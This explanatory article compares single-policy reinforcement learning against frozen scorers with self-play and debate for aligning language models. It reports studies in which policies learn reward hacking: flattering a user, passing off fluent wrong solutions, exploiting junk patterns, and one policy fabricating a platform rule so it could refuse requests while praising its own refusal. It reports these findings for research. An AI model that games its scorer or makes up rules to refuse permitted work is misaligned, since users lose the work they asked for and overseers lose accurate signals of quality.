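# One-model reinforcement learning and two-model self-play for aligning language models with human values

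## The two ways of training and the terms they need

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after the models have learned to continue text from a very large amount of human writing. Reinforcement learning meant to make a model act on human values, for example by telling an unwelcome truth or refusing to help with a fraud, takes one of two broad forms. In one-model reinforcement learning, a single model produces responses and a scorer that doesn't change during training grades them. In two-model self-play, two models, or one model in two roles, learn from each other's behaviour. One may argue while the other rebuts, set problems while the other solves them, or attack while the other defends.

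The names are a little misleading, because most "two-model" training involves only one model, and most of it still uses a fixed scorer to assign rewards. Explaining why requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

### Policies, rewards and one step of training

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call this mapping from prompts to probabilities a policy. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) write it as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. A reward is a number that represents how good a response was, and the scorer is whatever assigns that number.

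*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train a model that writes its own practice environments. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and it is not. The policy writes four responses, and the scorer gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.5, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.22, which gives −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. It then adjusts the weights to make the two responses with positive results slightly more probable and the other two slightly less probable. The adjustment follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest, so methods of this kind are called policy gradient methods. Clipping removes the incentive to move a response's probability far in a single update, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from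 moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training.

Nothing in this step refers to honesty. If the response that scored 0.8 praised the plan, the step made the policy slightly more likely to flatter, and further steps with the same scorer will strengthen that tendency.

### Where the score comes from

Scorers come in three kinds. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. It scores one response at a time and learns to score the preferred responses higher. Training a policy on these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade or compare responses, and training on its verdicts is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An automatic checker runs tests on code or compares a final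 answer with an answer key, and training on its results is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the standard RLHF recipe, developers train the reward model, freeze it (stop updating it), and then train the policy against it.

None of these scorers measures quite what its designers care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as lossy compressions of a richer goal, and each loses something different. A reward model reduces the varied, context-dependent judgments of many people to one number. An LLM judge's blind spots carry over into its scores. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates, because a high score is often easier to get that way than by doing the task better. The result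 is called reward hacking, in which the policy raises the score without improving, or while worsening, what the score was meant to measure. A scorer's exploitability is how much unearned reward a policy can get from it.

### Games between two players

Self-play trains a model by having it play a game against itself, an earlier version of itself, or itself in another role. Many of these games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models on turn-based games, sets one player's reward to the negative of the other's. Debate training is very close to zero-sum. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player solves a mathematics problem, a second criticises the solution, and a judge votes several times on whether the answer is right. The solver's reward is the fraction r of the votes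 that go to it, and the critic's is 1 − r. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, so the game is strictly constant-sum, but adding a constant to a player's payoff changes neither its incentives nor the equilibria.

The remaining terms can be defined using rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. If the opponent throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to throw paper every time, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. A player's exploitability is how much a best response gains against them, which is 0.25 for this opponent and zero for someone who throws each shape a third of the time. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs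 alone, as when both players throw each shape a third of the time.

The same ideas apply to text. In the game that Tang and colleagues study, two policies answer the same prompt and a preference model gives the probability that one response beats the other. At the Nash equilibrium of the plain game, both players use the same policy, and no rival can beat it more than half the time on average. This equilibrium is only as good as the preference model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, use a Stackelberg equilibrium instead. A verifier that checks solutions commits to a strategy first, and the prover that writes the solutions then plays its best response. They add that training neural networks is not guaranteed to find such an equilibrium efficiently.

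A player can be unexploitable even when the scorer is highly exploitable. A player's exploitability is measured using the scores the judge awards, but measuring the scorer's requires a standard outside the game, namely what the response deserved. For example, if two debaters have both learned that the judge favours bold type and a confident tone, each may be playing a best response to the other, so that neither can gain by changing strategy, while the judge still rewards bold type.

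### Three choices inside "one model or two"

The question of whether training uses one model or two conflates three separate design choices: how many roles the training optimises, whether those roles share weights, and whether the scorer is frozen.

A second player does not have to learn. *Search Self-play* (2025) cites earlier systems that generate problems for a solver but train only the solver, so the problem-setter stays the same. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, the solver and critic both learn.

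Two learning roles can share weights, meaning that one network plays both and only the prompt tells them apart. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has a Challenger that writes instructions and a Solver that follows them, and the Challenger is the same model as the Solver with a special prompt added. Sharing weights saves memory, and a model that improves in one role faces a stronger opponent in the other. However, Kenton and colleagues note that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. Among systems in which one role sets tasks for another, Liu and colleagues list Absolute Zero, *Language Self-Play* and *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) as sharing weights, and R-Zero and Tool-R0 as training two separate models that start from the same base.

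Whether the scorer learns is a separate choice from whether the roles share weights. Kenton and colleagues never update their judge, while Kirchner and colleagues retrain their verifier every round on solutions that provers from earlier rounds wrote. Their prover is one model with two prompts. It earns reward for convincing correct solutions in its helpful role and for convincing wrong solutions in its sneaky role. A scorer can also learn while sharing weights with the other roles. In Multi-Agent Evolve, which *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a proposer, a solver and a judge share one model, and all three learn. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, varied the two choices one at a time. It compared fully shared weights to small role-specific add-ons, and it compared a verifier that keeps learning to frozen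 verifiers.

In self-play for safety training, an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and a defender learns to refuse. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes most of this work as mutual adaptation between players in a fixed environment, which it defines to include the feedback the players receive. It records one exception, TriPlay-RL, which trains the evaluator as a third player.

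| Arrangement | Roles that learn | Weights | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | One: the answerer | One policy; the reward model is a separate network | Frozen while the policy trains |
| Debate (Kenton and colleagues) | Two: solver and critic | Shared | Frozen LLM judge |
| Prover-verifier training (Kirchner and colleagues) | Three: helpful prover, sneaky prover, verifier | Shared by the two provers; the verifier is a separate, smaller model | Verifier changes each round; the answer key is fixed |
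| Preference self-play (Tang and colleagues) | One: an answerer that competes with its own current version | Shared | Fixed outside preference model |
| Task-setter and solver | Two | Shared in Absolute Zero and SPADE; separate in R-Zero and Tool-R0 | Mostly fixed checks; in SPADE they change with the tasks |
| Attacker and defender | Two; three in TriPlay-RL | One model in Self-RedTeam; other systems keep two | Mostly fixed feedback; TriPlay-RL trains the evaluator |

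In simultaneous training, both players' weights change in the same step, as in the debate experiments, where each batch holds examples of both roles. In alternating training, one player learns while the other is frozen, and then they swap. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) alternates between training a generator that writes false statements and a detector that learns to catch them. The frozen detector supplies the reward while the generator learns, and frozen generators supply the examples while the detector learns. The detector is thus a scorer in one phase and a policy in the next, so the term "frozen" applies to it only during the phase in which it scores.

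Shared weights are the more common design, though the evidence comes from definitions and short lists rather than a full count. *Search Self-play* defines self-play for language models as one target model playing different roles, and three of the five task-setting systems above fit that definition. According to *Self-Questioning Language Models*, even when there are two networks, both usually start as copies of the same pretrained model.

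The claim that most scorers are frozen has better support. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed self-play studies by subject and found them concentrated where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and code. Compilers and answer keys do not change during training. There are exceptions even in these subjects. In SPADE, the model writes the checking code along with each task, so the checks change as the task-setter does. Where *Self-Questioning Language Models* has no answer key, it counts the solver's most frequent answer as correct, so the standard changes with the solver.

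Debate with a frozen judge is RLAIF plus a trained opponent. The judge can still be exploited, but the opponent is meant to make that harder. Prover-verifier training adds opponents and also retrains the verifier that scores the answers, so if it beats a one-model baseline, either change could be the cause.

### What values ask for, and why the evidence is mathematical

The right answer in value alignment is harder to specify than the answer to a sum, which is the same whoever asks. Wang and colleagues mention truthfulness, helpfulness and safety, and stress that such goals have many criteria and depend on context. For example, a person with a frightening diagnosis may want both the truth and some gentleness, and two thoughtful people may disagree about how to balance the two. A model can get every fact right and still handle this badly. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell what a rising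 score means. The policy may be giving better responses, or it may have learned what the scorer rewards.

In mathematics, researchers can use an answer key to check whether a rising reward reflects better solutions. They train the policy on the judge's verdicts alone and use the key only to measure how often the judge is right. Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 55 of the correct solutions and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Later, the policy is no better at mathematics, but the judge accepts 58 correct solutions and 35 wrong ones. The acceptance rate, and with it the average reward, has risen from 65% to 93%, and wrong solutions account for 25 of those 28 percentage points. Without the key, researchers would see only the rise in reward. Kenton and colleagues track the agreement between verdict and truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which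 is 1 when the judge is always right and 0 when its verdicts carry no information. In this example, it falls from about 0.68 to about 0.18. They count such a fall over the course of training as reward hacking.

Mathematics is a good place to catch a scorer's errors, so much of the evidence on alignment methods comes from problems with no moral content. It is still unclear how far this evidence applies to moral questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective domains a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or sycophantic argument from a sound one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, say that without further tests, their results in code and logic are not evidence of transfer to fuzzier domains.

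Judging models may be unreliable without a written rubric. Yu and colleagues gave nine of them 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The models' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a rubric and from 0.64 to 0.84 with one. But somebody has to write the rubric, and on questions of value that means deciding in advance much of what people disagree about.

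## One model trained against a fixed scorer

With a frozen scorer, it is possible to write down exactly what training aims at and, for a small example, to solve it on paper. The usual objective is the expected score minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and E averages it over responses from the policy π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero if the policy matches the reference model π_ref, and it grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in where r comes from.

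### The optimal policy

Adding a little probability to one response changes J at the rate r − β(log(π/π_ref) + 1). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise J would rise if some probability moved from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate. It follows that log(π/π_ref) equals r/β plus a constant, which gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

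where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) contains the full derivation and a proof that there is only one optimum.

The earlier example of the user with the unsound business plan can be simplified to two possible responses. An honest answer scores 0.5. A flattering answer wrongly scores 1, but the reference model gives it only one time in a thousand. Under the optimal policy, the odds of a flattering answer against an honest one are (0.001/0.999) × exp(0.5/β). The last column below assumes that the correct scores are 0.5 for the honest answer and 0 for the flattering one.

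| β | exp(0.5/β) | Share of flattering answers | Average score | Average score deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Because β is inside an exponential, cutting it to a quarter of its value multiplies the share of flattery by about 80. At β = 0.05 the KL divergence is about 6.4, so the policy incurs a penalty of 0.32 and gains 0.48 in average score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses the reference model can produce at all.

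At β = 0.2 the penalty almost eliminates the flattery, but it would do the same to an equally rare good answer. Suppose the response that scores 1 instead explains what is wrong with the plan, suggests a way to fix it and fully deserves its score. If the reference model gives that response one time in a thousand, the optimal policy still gives it only 1.2% of the time. The formula depends only on the score and the reference probability, so the penalty holds back rare improvements as much as rare exploits. Setting β is therefore partly a guess about whether exploits or improvements are more common among the high-scoring responses that the reference model seldom gives.

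### One training step

Nobody computes this optimum directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Training approximates the optimum using samples. PPO (proximal policy optimization), another policy gradient method, combines the reward model's score and the KL penalty into one reward.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses a typical GRPO setup. In each step the policy answers 32 problems eight times each, giving 256 responses. The algorithm normalises the judge's verdicts within each group of eight to get each response's advantage. For each token (a word or part of a word), it divides the probability under the new weights by the probability under the weights that wrote the response, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Clipping stops the objective from rewarding further change once the ratio rises above 1.28 in a response with a positive advantage,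 or falls below 0.8 in one with a negative advantage. For example, if a token in a response with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.128 in that step.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from its latest version, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. A KL penalty limits the distance from the original policy, but Lyu and colleagues left it out.

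Training can reinforce only the responses that the policy samples. With 256 responses per step, an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled appears about once every four steps. The formula for the optimum does not show how long such an answer takes to become common, or whether it does so at all in a run of ordinary length.

### What a fixed target makes possible

The main advantage of a frozen scorer is that it applies the same standard throughout training, so researchers can plot progress on a single curve. If an opponent were learning at the same time, a falling score could mean either a worse policy or a better opponent. With a frozen scorer, researchers can also rerun an experiment with one thing changed. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with the same starting weights, judge and random seed, but added a rule that rejected one exploit, to see which exploit the policy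 would find instead.

A fixed scorer can still become less accurate as the policy changes. The policy's responses become less like those developers used to train or test the scorer, and the scorer may make quite different errors on the new responses.

### The rise and fall of true reward

The classic measurements of this effect are from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a standard of truth that they could consult very often, which ruled out people. They let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy on a proxy's scores, without a KL penalty, and tracked the scores that the gold model would have given. The proxy's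 scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − b log d)

where α and b are fitted constants. (Gao and colleagues write β for b, but it is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above.)

The slope of this curve is α − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(α/b − 1), where the gold score equals b times d. With the illustrative values α = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or a KL divergence of 7.4, and the gold score there is 1.36. The gold score falls back to zero at a KL divergence of about 55, and any further training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. If b is 0.4 instead, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20, with a gold score of 1.79.

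Larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same α, so a better reward model made the peak higher and later. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so policy size mattered less than one might expect. More comparison data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

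Gao and colleagues did not expect the curve to hold indefinitely. They thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they warned against extrapolating it to models that could.

### How fast policies fool a judge

More recent experiments replace the reward model with an LLM judge. One explanation for judge hacking is the gap in ability between the policy and the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a single-player baseline against a frozen judge as a comparison for debate, and reported that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy.

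*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares this account with another, in which the judge's own quality matters more. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, in 12 pairings with eight frozen judges. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. In all 11 pairings where he logged the judge's acceptance rate, it rose during training. Yet average accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any pairing, and in some it collapsed. With one small judge, the acceptance rate for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's answers rose from 62% to 100% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

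The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one, every step is correct until the last, which gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. To check whether the judge was at fault, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge's rewards were the problem for that policy. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with the key.

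Wang measured hacking by the share of the judge's initial ability to reject wrong answers that was lost during training. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge reached a 50% loss after about 26 steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge took about 90. The gap in ability was larger in the first pairing, so if a larger gap delayed hacking, the first pairing should have taken at least as long. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be hacked less in the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Size alone was a poor predictor, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different model families, lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their ability to reject wrong answers.

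These results are evidence against the gap account but do not refute it. Wang could not separate the two accounts statistically with 12 pairings, and repeated runs differed a lot. In one pairing, hacking passed the halfway mark at step 119 in one run but never did in the other three, the longest of which lasted 250 steps. He also directed the project alone, with an AI model doing the computations. The more important limitation for oversight is that only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The data include almost no cases of a judge clearly less able than the model it scores, which is the situation that worries people most.

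### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues studied judges that do see a reference answer. Several still accepted junk, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. To predict which of these patterns a policy would learn to exploit, the researchers multiplied two rates measured before training: how often the starting policy produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying the result by the 256 responses in a step gives the pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits expected per step. A pattern that makes up 4% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6, while one that makes up 0.5% and always passes has an exposure of about 1.3.

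Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy hardly ever produced such patterns on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns they tracked, so they seeded the patterns into an earlier stage of fine-tuning, in different doses. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit at least one pattern, and the first it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That first pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in 6 of those 12 runs, and the one the policy produced most often in 2. In six further runs, they seeded only two patterns, chosen so that one had the higher exposure and the other had the higher acceptance or production rate, and the predictions they had recorded beforehand were right in all six.

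The judge's overall accuracy predicted very little about whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a verifier with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate model it was built from (93.3%) in only one of three. Accuracy tests measure how a judge handles ordinary answers, which by definition exclude exploits.

Policies exploited the judges only on hard problems, which may be because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If an exploit is the only one of eight responses to earn a reward, its advantage is about 2.5. If it is one of six that do, its advantage is about 0.5. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

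Exposure predicts which exploit the policy learns first, but not necessarily which one it ends up with. In four runs, the policy first learned the exploit that the judge accepted less often, and in three of them the other exploit had replaced it by step 300. The formula for the optimum predicts this when there is no KL penalty, because the response with the highest score then eventually dominates, however rare it was at the start. It is less clear how well such an audit would work on a large model, because the researchers planted these patterns and knew them in advance, whereas a more capable policy may find exploits that nobody has listed.

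### Judging answers that nobody can check

None of this involves a question of value. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it uses open-ended instructions, such as requests for essays and advice. The study copied the 2022 arrangement, with the large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Smaller judges learned to imitate the gold judge's scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some gave a score at once, and others reasoned in writing first.

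Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge was hacking it by the end, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Training against the larger reasoning judges looked successful from the scores alone, because the gold judge's scores kept rising too, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that one policy, with 8 billion parameters, had learned to refuse requests. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it claimed that a platform policy forbade such writing, made up the text of that policy, inserted a false end-of-response marker and added a note praising its own refusal. They found the same strategy in the 100 outputs they inspected. It fooled both the training judge and the gold judge. It also worked on a public benchmark judged by a third model, GPT-4.1, where the policy scored 89.6% for creative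 writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. Gao and colleagues had thought their own models too weak for this kind of active manipulation, but here a small policy used it on much larger judges.

Again, testing judges on fixed answers did little to predict which ones policies would hack. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first agreed with the gold judge slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86 on a standard measure of agreement). But the gold judge gave low scores to policies trained against the non-reasoning judge and very high scores to a policy trained against the reasoning judge. Adding written rubrics raised the non-reasoning judge's agreement to 0.90, but policies still hacked it.

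Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using an LLM as a verifier to check each response against a list of weighted criteria. They compared up to twelve verifiers and had three frontier models grade the trained models. The verifier that agreed best with these graders was not always the best one to train with. On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the graders. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, came within about one point of the best verifier on average, at roughly 1% of the graders' cost.

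This tolerance had limits. The smallest policy ended well below its starting score when it trained with LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the markers. Qwen3 8B also produced policies that scored below their starting point, although it agreed fairly well with the markers. Plesner and colleagues did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds, so small differences between verifiers mean little.

### Random errors and errors a policy can seek out

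Distinguishing random errors from non-random ones might reconcile these findings. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If its errors are random, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong answer of any kind receives 0.2. Updates are noisier than with a perfect checker, but on average they still favour correct answers.

Now suppose the checker accepts 20% of the wrong answers because they open with a claim of authority, and it never rejects an answer that opens this way. A test on a fixed set of answers could still show the same error rates. But a wrong answer with that opening now earns a reward of 1, which is more than the average correct answer earns. The policy can learn to open every answer that way, after which being correct no longer affects the reward.

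Gao and colleagues analysed the case where the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The expected gold score then rises with the proxy score at a slope of Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, each extra proxy point raises the expected gold score by half a point. Such noise slows improvement but never reverses it, so the fall in their curve must have another cause. They attribute most of it to the policy moving towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

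The distinction accounts well for a result that Plesner and colleagues cite from earlier work by some of the same team. Random errors in up to 20% of the rewards from coding tests lowered a policy's performance by only about one point, and such errors have no pattern for a policy to learn. In the experiments of Wang, Lyu and Liu, by contrast, the judges' errors were associated with particular kinds of answer.

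This explanation fits the main result with cheap verifiers less well. Those verifiers were ordinary LLM judges, whose errors are unlikely to be random, yet most of the policies still improved. The runs, at about 100 steps, may have been too short for exploits to emerge. Policies in the reasoning-judge study needed 700 or more steps to find their most effective exploit, though their learning rate was five times lower. Long lists of criteria may also be harder to satisfy with one trick, but Liu and colleagues' judges were exploited despite using rubrics. More worryingly, some policies may have learned to exploit their verifiers without the frontier markers detecting it. Plesner and colleagues ran no dedicated test for exploitable biases, and a high mark from a strong judge is weak evidence given the results with gpt-oss-120b.

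It is also unclear whether the reward caused the improvement. Plesner and colleagues mention experiments in which one family of models improved even when trained on random rewards. Later researchers attributed this to a side effect of clipping and to contamination (test material had leaked into the models' earlier training).

### Remedies with one policy and a frozen scorer

The KL penalty is the standard remedy, and it succeeds in the worked example, but it has done less well in experiments. Gao and colleagues found that varying the penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues added a penalty when training with non-reasoning judges, and the policies still hacked the judges. Wang, Lyu and Plesner trained without an effective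 penalty, so their results don't show whether one would have helped.

As the formula shows, the penalty works less well against exploits that the reference model already uses often. If the reference model flattered one time in 20 instead of one in 1,000, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 would flatter 39% of the time. The right β depends on how common the exploit is and how much the scorer overrates it, and developers rarely know either in advance.

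Some developers loosen the penalty by resetting the reference model to the current policy from time to time. In theory, four rounds at β = 0.2 lead to the same optimum as one round at β = 0.05, which in the example takes flattery from 1.2% to 96%. But in experiments reported in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resets gave a significantly higher true reward than a lower β. The optimum can't explain this difference, so the path of training must matter too.

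An ensemble scores each response with several frozen scorers and combines the results, for instance by taking the lowest. If a second scorer gives the flattering answer 0.2, the honest answer again scores higher, but the ensemble doesn't help if the same flattery fools both scorers. The evidence on whether the same answers fool different scorers is mixed. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly worked on the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the two larger ones partly worked. The fake refusals in the reasoning-judge study fooled three judges from two developers.

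Early stopping means ending the run before the true reward falls. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn rewards without solving them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. Stopping at the peak would have kept nearly all of the benefit. But the training reward climbed to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps and stayed there, so it didn't show when the true reward peaked. Deng and colleagues could find the peak only because they also tested the model on problems without the loophole.

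Developers need a source of ground truth, such as an answer key or people who read the outputs, to know when to stop training. A stronger judge may not be enough. In the reasoning-judge study, the gold judge's scores rose fastest once the policy had learned to fool it, so a developer who relied on those scores would have kept training.

Deng and colleagues propose using the ground truth at the start instead. They had noticed that in a clean run the main direction in which training moves the weights stays fairly steady, while in a hacking run it drifts. The similarity between the directions at steps 20 and 80 averaged about 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 less in the other. Their method first trains the model briefly on clean, supervised examples. It then applies singular value decomposition to the change in each weight matrix, which ranks the directions of change by size, and keeps the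 K largest as trusted directions. During reinforcement learning it replaces each gradient G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ gives more weight to the larger ones. The method discards any part of the gradient that lies outside the trusted directions.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
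| Gradient regularisation (penalises large gradients) | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

These differences are large, but the study is preliminary and covers only one small model and one type of loophole. Deng and colleagues claim only to delay hacking. With K = 1, the policy did not reach the hacking regime within 400 steps, but with K = 5 and K = 10 they report no hacking only up to step 200. The method also requires clean examples. In mathematics an answer key can supply them, but for the business plan, developers would first have to decide how blunt a good answer should be.

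## Why training models against each other was proposed for oversight

The remedies for a scorer that a model can exploit all depend on a person recognising a good answer. As models become more capable, fewer people can do this. Someone who could not have written a long program, or a proof in an unfamiliar field, may not notice its errors. Scalable oversight is supervision meant to keep working when the model is more capable than its supervisor. One way to attempt it is to reward a second model for finding flaws in the first model's answers.

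*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a game. Two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

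### The three premises

Debate was proposed for tasks where people can't reliably judge a model's answer unaided. A model can learn some tasks, such as picking up a block, by imitating people. People can't demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can tell a good one from a bad one, which is enough for RLHF. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw that the judge would miss but might recognise if someone pointed it out. That criticism could also be wrong, so it must be open to criticism too, and so on. In debate, two models continue this exchange until they reach a point that the judge can settle.

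A model rewarded for satisfying a judge gains nothing by revealing flaws in its own answer, but in a zero-sum game its opponent gains by pointing them out. The opponent must be about as capable as the answerer, since a much stronger model could tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Self-play with shared weights meets this requirement.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that the players can see and the judge can't. Alice, who is honest, says it shows a cat and identifies one spot as the cat's green eye. Bob says it shows a dog and the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave some green above or below the spot.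 Each lie commits Bob to further claims about the picture, until the players disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal. When the researchers played this game informally, the honest player usually won.

A debate follows only one line of argument, so it can be short even when the full set of considerations is far too large to read. If both players are strong, that line is also evidence about all the others, because a player would have used a better reply if one had existed. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge may feel certain after every turn and be wrong each time, so the debate should end only when one side has nothing more to say that would change the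 judge's mind.

If the last premise holds, honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that both agents then try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. They treat the premise as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings but not others.

### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable step

To see how far debate could extend a judge's reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a program can answer the questions in the class P. If an agent gives it a proposed solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP, which the researchers compare to ordinary reinforcement learning. With two agents who take turns, Alice can win on question q if

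∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement x₀ so that, whatever Bob says at each turn, she has a reply that leads to H deciding in her favour. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

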